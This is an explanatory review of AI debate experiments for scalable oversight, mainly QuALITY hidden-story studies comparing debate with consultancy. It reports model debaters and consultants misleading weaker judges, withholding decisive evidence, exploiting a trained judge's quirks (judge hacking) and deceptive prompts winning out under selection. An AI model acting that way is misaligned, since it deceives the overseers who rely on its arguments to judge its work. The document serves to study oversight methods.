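# AI debate experiments: do results from multiple-choice questions carry over to plans and to arguments debaters invent?

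## What is a debate experiment, and why have so many used multiple-choice questions?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two debaters, often copies of one AI model, argue for different answers to a question before a judge, who decides which side is right. The judge is a person or a weaker model, and knows less or can do less than the debaters. A debate experiment tests whether judges reach the right answer more often after a debate than with some other kind of help or none. Many of the best-known experiments have used two-option questions about a short story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot.

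### The problem and the 2018 proposal

Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their output, which works only if the raters can tell good output from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) gives the example of people with no medical training trying to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book. They might accept only the answers that the model repeats under many different prompts, but a model can be consistently wrong. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

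*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks by how much a human can still do. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as picking up a block. They cannot perform others but recognise success when they see it, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. In harder cases, an answer has flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be wrong too, and so might a criticism of that criticism. In debate, two agents therefore keep attacking each other's statements until the dispute comes down to something the judge can settle.

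In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and a judge picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each agent for winning. After training, developers can use an agent's answer without running the rest of the debate. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument out of a huge number of possible ones. The hope is that one line is enough, because a strong opponent would have picked the most damaging objection available.

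This hope can be made exact in mathematics. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob chooses again, and the range shrinks until a single number remains, which the judge tests. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers this takes about n rounds, and the judge does only some addition and one test. Irving and colleagues prove a general version for a judge limited to polynomial time, whose work grows only as a fixed power of the size of the question. Such a judge can check a proposed solution to a problem in the class NP. With perfect play and enough rounds, debate extends the judge's reach to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most computer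 scientists believe is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Real debaters do not play perfectly, and human judges make mistakes.

For people and language models, the proposal therefore rests on the paper's empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This could fail if a judge clings to a false belief whatever the honest side argues and a debater learns to exploit that, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge hacking. It could also fail if a long argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find.

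### Pixels that nobody can invent

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment without words. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to name a digit from six lit pixels picked at random, and on its own it got 59.4% right. The debaters were search programs that could see the whole image. Before play, one declared the true digit and the other declared a false one. They then took turns revealing a lit pixel until the judge had six, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

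The honest side won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% alone and 85.2% with debate. For each image, the experimenters played out all nine possible lies and credited the liar if any of them worked, which helps offset the advantage of choosing between two digits rather than ten. The honest side won much less often when the liar did not have to commit in advance, at 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

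Much of this depends on debaters being unable to fake evidence. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plainer account of the same work, describes a game in which Alice tries to pass off a 5 as a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which both digits share, and Bob answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. Alice can choose pixels that mislead, but they must really be in the image. Irving and colleagues treat this as a condition of the method, since people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

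They also built a game in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, true or false, but each could reveal one pixel that was guaranteed to be genuine. In informal play at OpenAI, the honest side tended to win. The pixel was useful largely as a threat. If Alice lied about the colour of a spot, Bob could expose her by revealing it, so if he didn't object, that counted as agreement.

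Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems that think better than they do. Both games use a more convenient substitute, in which the debaters merely know more than the judge.

### A hidden story in place of a hidden image

The reading experiments keep that substitution but use a story instead of an image. A source that the debaters can read and the judge cannot is a *hidden text*. Hidden texts usually come from QuALITY, a reading test made to measure how well language models handle long documents. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to read whole stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and write questions with four answer options each. Other workers then answered the questions with no time limit. Five more had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and then 5 seconds to choose an answer. If most of these hurried readers got a question wrong,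 it went into the HARD subset, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. The speed test was meant to find questions that a keyword search can't answer.

Readers with unlimited time also marked which wrong option was the most tempting. Debate researchers keep that option and the right one, and drop the other two. They mostly use the science fiction stories, since a judge has no outside knowledge of an invented plot. In an early study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave readers one written argument for each side and found that this didn't help them. Michael and colleagues then had people, mostly university debaters, argue over several rounds. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ran the format at scale with the language models of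 the time.

### One debate from question to score

The story and quotes in this example are made up; the rules are those of Michael and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues.

Suppose a debate experiment uses a story in which a pilot named Orla brings a supply ship to a mining station and refuses to dock. The question is why she refuses. Option A, the correct answer, is that she suspects the crew are dead, and option B is that she owes the harbourmaster money. The judge sees the question and both options but not the story. The two debaters read the whole story, and the experimenters randomly assign each of them a different option, so one of them has to defend B whatever they believe.

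In the opening round, the debater for A quotes a line about the station: "the same three windows had been lit since Tuesday". The debater for B quotes Orla: "I'd sooner drift than pay that man again". Software then checks whether each quote appears in the story. In Khan and colleagues' version, it ignores punctuation and capitalization but otherwise requires an exact match. Both quotes match, so the judge sees each marked as a *verified quote*. A quote that didn't match would be marked as unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotes.

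In the second round, B's debater adds that Orla "still owed eleven months of fees". That line isn't in the story, and the software marks it unverified. A's debater points this out and also quotes the sentence after Orla's remark, "She laughed and counted out the coins", which shows that her complaint was a joke about a bill she paid.

The software caught the invented line but not the joke, because it checks only whether the quoted words appear in the text, not who says them, in what tone, or what comes next. The opponent has to supply that context, and a weak opponent may fail to. But without the check, Khan and colleagues warn, B's debater could make up a different story in which B is true, and the judge would have no way to find out.

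Khan and colleagues' debates last three rounds, and in each round the debaters write simultaneously, with at most 150 words each. Michael and colleagues let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop, and they limit each debater's turn to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. Some limit is necessary because the debaters could otherwise quote the whole story. Samuel Bowman, who worked on both studies, said in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that this is what happens if a debate is long enough, and the judge can then read the story and ignore the argument.

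Suppose the judge continues twice and then settles on an 80% probability for A. Khan and colleagues' main measure is *accuracy*, the share of verdicts that pick the right option, and this one counts as right. Michael and colleagues also reward well-placed confidence. Their judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Here that comes to −0.32 − 0.10, or −0.42. A judge who had put 80% on B would have scored −2.42, and one who stopped at the outset on fifty-fifty would have scored −1. Over many debates the best policy is to report what one actually believes and to stop once another round isn't worth its cost. Each debater scores the logarithm of the probability on their own side, with no charge for length.

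Researchers score verdicts against the *ground truth*, the independently known correct answer. For QuALITY, the dataset's annotators settled each answer by majority vote. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, to rate these official answers. The debaters called 10% of them arguable and 3% wrong or probably wrong, so the researchers estimated that even a judge with the full text would score only about 92.5%.

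### What researchers compare debate with

A judge's accuracy in debate is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the judge would have been without the debate. The simplest baseline is *direct answering*, in which the judge answers with no help from debaters or an adviser. When the judge can't read the story, this is close to guessing. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

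In *consultancy*, the baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced, a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. The experimenters assign that answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time, and the judge knows this is possible. The adviser gets double the word allowance so that each round contains as much argument as a round of debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, with a single persuasive source that may be misleading the rater.

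### Why this format caught on

Debate is for questions whose answers the supervisor can't check. If nobody else can check them either, an experimenter can't tell whether the judge got them right. A reading test avoids this problem because the experimenters know answers that the judge doesn't.

Hiding the text also lets researchers control how much more the debaters know than the judge. Khan and colleagues first tried debates on general knowledge and science tests, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judges based on GPT-4 did worse with debate than without it on nearly all of those tests, and a weaker judge, Claude 2, did no better when the debaters were stronger. The researchers suspected that a judge with its own knowledge can ignore the debate. Those models are long out of date, but the result explains why the researchers chose to hide the text. When the story is hidden,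 the judge has to rely on the debaters even if it is the same model as they are. The judge's accuracy when it can read the story gives an upper limit for comparison.

A more practical difficulty was that chat models rewarded for honesty in training often gave up when told to defend a wrong answer. The judge's accuracy then looks excellent, but the experiment hasn't tested debate. Debaters conceded less on questions about a long story with a tempting wrong option, because the story nearly always contains something to quote for either side.

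Multiple-choice questions are also easy to score. Pang and colleagues chose them because automatic measures of free-text answers are unreliable. In debate experiments, too, a program can compare the judge's verdict with the labeled answer, so no expert has to grade anything. Khan and colleagues could therefore collect 6,476 human judgments across their trials and far more from models.

But the format tests debate only narrowly. Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, acknowledged this in a forum reply to a critic. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most findings on debate still come from settings where the judge can't see the reference material, which it regards as an artificial barrier. Three features of the format matter most for what follows, because later tasks remove them.

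- **A fixed pair of options.** Somebody has already written two answers and made sure that exactly one is right, so the judge never has to consider that both debaters are wrong. In the 2018 proposal the agents chose their own answers and could even agree. A model that writes a program or a plan produces one proposal, with no ready-made rival and perhaps several faults.
- **A checkable source.** Everything relevant is in one text, and software can confirm a quotation from it in an instant. A claim about the economy, or about what will happen if a company follows a certain plan, has no such text behind it.
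- **A known answer.** The label exists before the debate starts. For a plan that nobody has carried out, the experimenter may be as unsure as the judge.

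## Does debate help when debaters quote a text the judge cannot read?

Researchers began testing debate on QuALITY stories in 2022, with people writing the arguments, and at first it didn't help. Most experiments from 2023 on found that it did, with judges usually about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. The later experiments differed in several ways, and the most important was probably that their judges couldn't read the story.

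### Two null results, with the story open

For their one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one of the two answers in at most 500 characters and attached one to three short excerpts as evidence. Writers did not reply to each other's arguments. They earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

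The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could see the whole story for only 90 seconds. Giving them the excerpts improved their accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, they got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and excerpts, and 71.7% with the story, excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

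More time would probably not have changed this. Most judges submitted an answer before the clock ran out, and pilot runs with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently, so neither could point out what the other had left out. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

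In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added the missing replies. Professional writers wrote a counter-argument to each existing argument, supported by further excerpts. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment with access to the story. Each judge gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, and could abstain. For comparison, the judges also answered questions with the excerpts but no arguments.

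With excerpts only, 74.8% of final verdicts were right, 17.5% were wrong, and the rest were abstentions. With arguments and counter-arguments, 72.2% were right and 20.7% were wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong verdicts fell to 13–14%, with or without arguments. Badly written arguments don't seem to explain the result, because readers who checked a sample rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

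### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let the arguments run longer. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, and six were members of the research team. The researchers also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as debater and as consultant, but the judges were always human.

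| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and sessions were about two-thirds as long. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, so judges weren't simply reading it through the quotes. But human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored above −1, the score for stopping immediately and giving each answer a 50% chance. In the other three conditions, what judges learned didn't make up for the penalties for extra rounds and misplaced confidence.

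The ten-point gap was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also started the conditions at different times, with debates beginning in February 2023, consultancies in June and GPT-4 sessions in July, and the participants changed over those months. Judges learned the right answer after every session, so they could improve with practice. The researchers checked their results with partial controls for these differences.

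GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. On a five-point scale for how well debaters answered their opponents, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and people 2.5.

GPT-4 was also bad at misleading judges. When it argued alone for the wrong answer, judges got the question right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge in 40% of sessions. Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looked safe mainly because of this weakness, which Michael and colleagues suggest may come partly from its training to be helpful and honest.

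### One statement each from Claude 2

Earlier attempts at debate at Anthropic had failed because the models lost track of the argument over several rounds and didn't engage with each other. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, therefore had each debater write a single statement without seeing the other's. The debaters could quote as much as they liked from the story, which was hidden from the judge, and software checked the quotes. The debaters and the judge were all fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's model Claude 2.

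Radhakrishnan trained the debater by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. The reward for an argument was the margin by which the judge preferred its side. The judge learned separately from the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy was 73.1% before this training and 77.7% after 50 steps.

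With direct answering, accuracy was about 67%, and training on the same 1,586 questions didn't raise it. Debate therefore added about 6 points before training and 11 after. The gain would have looked much larger against a coin toss, because the wording of the questions and answers reveals a fair amount about which answer is correct.

### Choosing the most persuasive of sixteen arguments

Khan and colleagues got a clearer result from model debaters without training them. They used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-N sampling. Each turn, a debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Like the judge, this copy couldn't read the story. They used the same method for consultants.

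For the human trial, the researchers recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed with each other and explained themselves well. They did not select for accuracy, because a method meant for questions without known answers shouldn't depend on knowing the answers. In the main test, which collected 953 judgments on 47 questions, judges were 88% accurate after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. With no help they were 60% accurate, though that figure comes from a separate run on 24 questions.

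As judge, GPT-4-Turbo scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. When it could read the story, it scored 92.5%. The researchers repeated the comparison on 400 questions with several judge models, and each judge scored higher with debate than with consultancy.

Much of the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy for GPT-4-Turbo comes from its low accuracy as a judge in consultancy. Always believing the consultant gives 50% accuracy, and GPT-4-Turbo came close to that. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge can't do this in a debate, because the debaters defend different answers.

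Letting human judges ask the debaters questions between rounds made no difference to accuracy in debate. This surprised the researchers, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debaters toward whatever seems unclear. Accuracy in debate did rise, to between 95% and 98%, when several people judged the same question and the researchers weighted their votes by confidence.

### Training debaters by self-play

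Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to write better arguments, whereas best-of-N sampling only chooses among arguments a model can already write. They first had a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, imitate transcripts from the two earlier studies. It then debated copies of itself over two turns.

At each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played the debate out from each of them and recorded how confident the judge was in that side at the end. They then trained the model to prefer the more successful speech, to a degree that depended on the size of the difference. If r₀ and r₁ are the average final confidences after the two speeches, the target probability of preferring the first is

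P = σ(γr₀ − γr₁)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and γ was 7 for debate. For example, if one speech leads to an average confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. The method is a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The correct answer plays no part in it. The debater learns only what wins.

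The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on the human verdicts from the earlier studies. Without fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before they were trained to persuade, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat.

Across 433 questions and debaters from different stages of training, the judge averaged 77% accuracy with debate and 68% with ordinary consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues then built two stronger versions of consultancy. In one, the judge assessed a separate consultancy for each answer and the researchers averaged its verdicts, which raised accuracy to 72%. In the other, called double consultancy, the judge read both consultants' speeches together and was 75% accurate.

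In double consultancy, the judge sees a case for each side, as in a debate, but neither side sees the other's case, so neither can reply. Replies therefore added at most about two points to judges' accuracy, and perhaps less, because the debaters had trained with an opponent and the consultants hadn't. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, which allow no replies, as after two-turn debates. The 2018 proposal relies on refutation to make debate work, but the researchers found little sign that it affected judges' decisions. Judges benefited instead from having evidence for both answers.

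### What changed between the null and the positive results?

The comparison column matters as much as the accuracy after debate. For the one-turn study, the table shows the largest group of questions.

| Study | Could the judge open the story? | Exchange | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Yes, for 90 seconds | One statement each | 71.7% | 73.3% with excerpts only |
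| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Yes, for up to 5 minutes | Statements and replies | 72.2% | 74.8% with excerpts only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No | Judge decides, 2.7 rounds on average | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Radhakrishnan, trained judge | No | One statement each | 77.7% | 67.0% with direct answering |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | No | Three rounds | 88% | 78% with consultancy |
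| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo judge | No | Three rounds | 76% | 54% with consultancy |
| Arnesen and colleagues | No | Two turns | 77% | 68% with consultancy |

According to Arnesen and colleagues, Michael and colleagues attributed their success to debates that were longer, more flexible and more interactive than the earlier ones. This was a reasonable guess in 2023, but later results count against most of it.

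Judges don't seem to have needed to interact with the debaters. They could ask questions in Michael and colleagues' study but couldn't question the writers in the studies that found no effect. However, Khan and colleagues' judges did equally well when they only read a finished transcript.

Debate length is harder to rule out as an explanation. The sessions in Michael and colleagues' study averaged about 1,000 words, much more than the early judges read. But Radhakrishnan's debaters made only one statement each and still helped. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, and that weaker ones got significantly worse after two. All this evidence comes from model judges, which are worse than people at following a long exchange. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds, because debaters need a second round to criticise their opponent and a third to respond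 to criticism.

Debater skill can't be the whole explanation either. The university debaters may well have been better than the freelance writers at making a case to a judge, and they could respond to an opponent in real time. But Claude 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also produced gains, and neither was obviously a better advocate than a professional writer who had read the story.

The remaining difference is the judge's access to the story. In the null studies, judges who saw no arguments still had the story and well-chosen excerpts, so arguments could help only by adding to that evidence. In the later studies, judges who saw no debate had either nothing to go on or only the quotes that one side had chosen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, overlooks this difference when it describes all the early QuALITY experiments as ones in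 which the judge sees only short verified quotes.

The accuracy figures suggest that debate looks so much better in the later study partly because it was compared with a worse alternative. Leaving out abstentions, judges in the two-turn study were right 81% of the time with excerpts and 78% with the full arguments, not very far below the 84% that Michael and colleagues' judges reached. Still, Michael and colleagues' judges did slightly better without the story than the two-turn judges did with it, which suggests that debate is a good way of finding the relevant parts of a text. The comparison is rough because the later studies filtered the questions differently and used different judges. No study in this series changed one feature at a time to show which differences between the unsuccessful and successful designs mattered.

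### Confidence and mistakes

It's useful to know which of a judge's verdicts to trust, as well as how accurate they are overall. A judge is well calibrated if verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and so on for other levels. Michael and colleagues grouped final verdicts into bands of confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.11 for human debate and 0.16 or 0.17 for the other three conditions. However, judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

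Khan and colleagues' human judges, by contrast, were underconfident after debates, though their scale stopped at 95%, which left less room for overconfidence. Their confidence still helped separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. When judges read fixed transcripts, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident as a judge. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the positions of the two answers, and was more than 98% confident both times.

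Both teams read the sessions that human judges got wrong and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In debates, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer argued badly. Michael and colleagues found that this debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the mistaken debates. Khan and colleagues, whose debaters were models, found that this debater chose quotes poorly in 67%. Often the story contained a line that settled the question, but the debater never quoted it.

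Judges made many mistakes of their own. Of the debates judged wrongly in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38%, and stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other, in 25%. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of wrongly judged debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, for instance because it depended on something the story implies but never states.

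Consultancy failed for a different reason. In 52% of mistaken consultancies in the earlier study and 74% in the later one, the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. If a judge asks for evidence against the consultant's answer and gets none, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is withholding it. In a debate, the opponent has every reason to present any such evidence.

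These errors suggest that more capable debaters would find the missing quote more often, while more capable consultants would get better at hiding it. But a more capable debater on the wrong side would also be better at misleading the judge, so an experiment is needed to determine which effect is larger.

### Do stronger debaters make judges more accurate?

Khan and colleagues measured a debater's skill by how often it persuades the judge, whether or not it is right. They built 20 debaters from several models, using different amounts of best-of-N sampling and, in some cases, a step in which the model revised its argument after criticism. These played a tournament, and each pair argued both sides of every question so that neither gained from an easier assignment. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. If two debaters have ratings E₁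 and E₂, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The strongest debater tested, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling, had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same sampling had a rating of −60. The rating formula gives GPT-4-Turbo a 76% chance of beating GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The researchers then calculated separate ratings for each debater's defense of right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive with the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. Finally, each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher rating. This was also true for judge models other than the one used to choose the arguments.

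There is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues showed them debates by two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%, although each experiment used different questions. They were about as accurate with Claude 2.1 as with GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though the two debaters' ratings were 139 points apart. The ratings are based on what persuades a model, so they may be a poor guide to what persuades people.

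Consultants, by contrast, lowered the judge's accuracy as sampling made them more persuasive, because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest start out much better at defending the truth, so selecting for persuasion can improve their lies more. The same could have happened in debate but didn't, presumably because an opponent was there to expose the lies.

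The other studies found smaller effects or none. In Michael and colleagues' study, debate accuracy was higher with human debaters than with GPT-4 (84% versus 78%), and consultancy accuracy was lower (74% versus 80%). This matches Khan and colleagues' pattern, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish GPT-4 debates from either human condition. Radhakrishnan found that training and best-of-N sampling both made debaters more persuasive, but he saw no strong relationship between debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy. He thought the models might not be capable enough for such a relationship to appear.

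Arnesen and colleagues have the best evidence that training helps. Their model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The accuracy gain is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.000001), but it is small given how much the debating improved. The consultants also became more persuasive during training, but the judge's accuracy with them didn't change. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges became less accurate as consultants became more skilled. The results differ perhaps because Arnesen and colleagues had trained their judge to be less credulous.

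Changes in the speeches help explain the difference. By the end of training, the debaters were quoting almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants seemed to quote less, though that trend was barely significant, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which was not involved in the training, judge the speeches. Its win rates for debaters correlated closely with the trained judge's (0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51), apparently because they had learned to exploit the trained judge's quirks.

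*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) offers similar but inconclusive evidence. The researchers improved the debaters' prompts and left the models unchanged. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rational argument, appeals to authority and deception, and in each of 20 generations kept the half that won most often and rewrote them. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, a prompt's rating correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy (r = 0.892). But that run used only ten questions and included prompts that the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In another run, deceptive prompts overtook rational ones in the last two generations, so selecting for wins doesn't always favor prompts that look honest.

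*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the strength of both debaters and judges. It reports that performance on QuALITY depended on model strength, but performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was mostly flat.

These results don't show whether the trend on hidden stories continues with the strongest models of 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters, but they have no privileged access to the answer, so the experiment can't extend the trend. The trend also depends on the two debaters being equally good. Radhakrishnan found that the judge's accuracy fell considerably when one debater was stronger than the other, and that training the judge reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

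## How much of that gain comes from the set-up?

Quanta Magazine reported that GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge in Khan and colleagues' study, was 76% accurate with debate and 54% accurate in "debate-free tests". The 54% comes from consultancy, though a reader could easily think the judge worked alone. The judge scored 48% with no help, so debate's gain is 22 points when compared with consultancy and 28 points when compared with the judge alone.

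Much of the benefit could come from the set-up. Debaters show the judge passages from a text it can't open, software guarantees that those passages are genuine, and consultancy may be an easy protocol to beat.

### Tasks with no hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate, consultancy and direct answering on 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. Three sets had a text hidden from the judge: QuALITY, the Wikipedia-based BoolQ, and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Five sets had no hidden text: ordinary GPQA, exam questions from many subjects, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The ninth set had college-level questions with images, which the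 judge could also see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Gemma 7B. When no text was hidden, three of the four judges had the same information as the debaters but less ability to use it. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, although the models are all from 2024 or earlier and none of the judges were human.

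| Task | Debate against consultancy | Debate against direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with a hidden text | Debate better | Debate better, except with Gemma 7B, which did no better |
| Questions without a text | Debate better | Better with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037); no significant difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1); worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Questions with images (Gemini 1.5 Pro only) | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

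Debate beat consultancy in every case, though Kenton and colleagues describe the gap for images as significant in their main text but not in an appendix. Debate's advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared when no text was hidden from the judge. It helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro slightly or not at all. Kenton and colleagues consider these two the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

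On the reading tasks, every judge did best when it simply read the text, including Gemma 7B. Debate was a partial substitute for reading. Khan and colleagues measure how good a substitute it was with the share of the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with the protocol − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy with no help)

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% with the story, so debate closed 63% of the gap ((76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48)) and consultancy closed 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60%.

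Debaters' skill also mattered less when there was no hidden text. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters of different strengths by how often they persuaded the judge. On the reading tasks, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On questions without a text, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less between debaters. A judge who can't open the text depends on the debaters for facts, so a debater's skill at finding them matters more.

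Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, none of which involved a hidden text. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. In 6 of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer chose a reading that favoured that answer. In the logic puzzles, then, the judge often couldn't follow a correct objection, whereas debates about hidden stories tended to go wrong because the honest debater failed to quote the right passage.

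Training might improve this. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges had seen many direct questions in training but few debates to assess, which would favour direct answering. They didn't test this. In most of their question sets, they also paired the right answer with a random wrong one rather than the most tempting one, which probably made the questions easier to answer without help.

### Quotes without arguments, and arguments without quotes

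An ablation by Khan and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect of quote checking. They removed parts of the debate to see how this affected the judge. GPT-4-Turbo debated and judged in three versions of the task, in which debaters could present only quotes, only arguments, or both, as in the main experiment.

The judge was most accurate with quotes alone. Adding arguments made it less accurate, and it was least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters on the wrong side could lie more easily. The written arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. The same thing happened in consultancy. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find that format more natural to read. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey partway through the study, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. This fits the 2022 studies by Parrish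 and colleagues, in which people who could open the story did no better with arguments than with excerpts alone.

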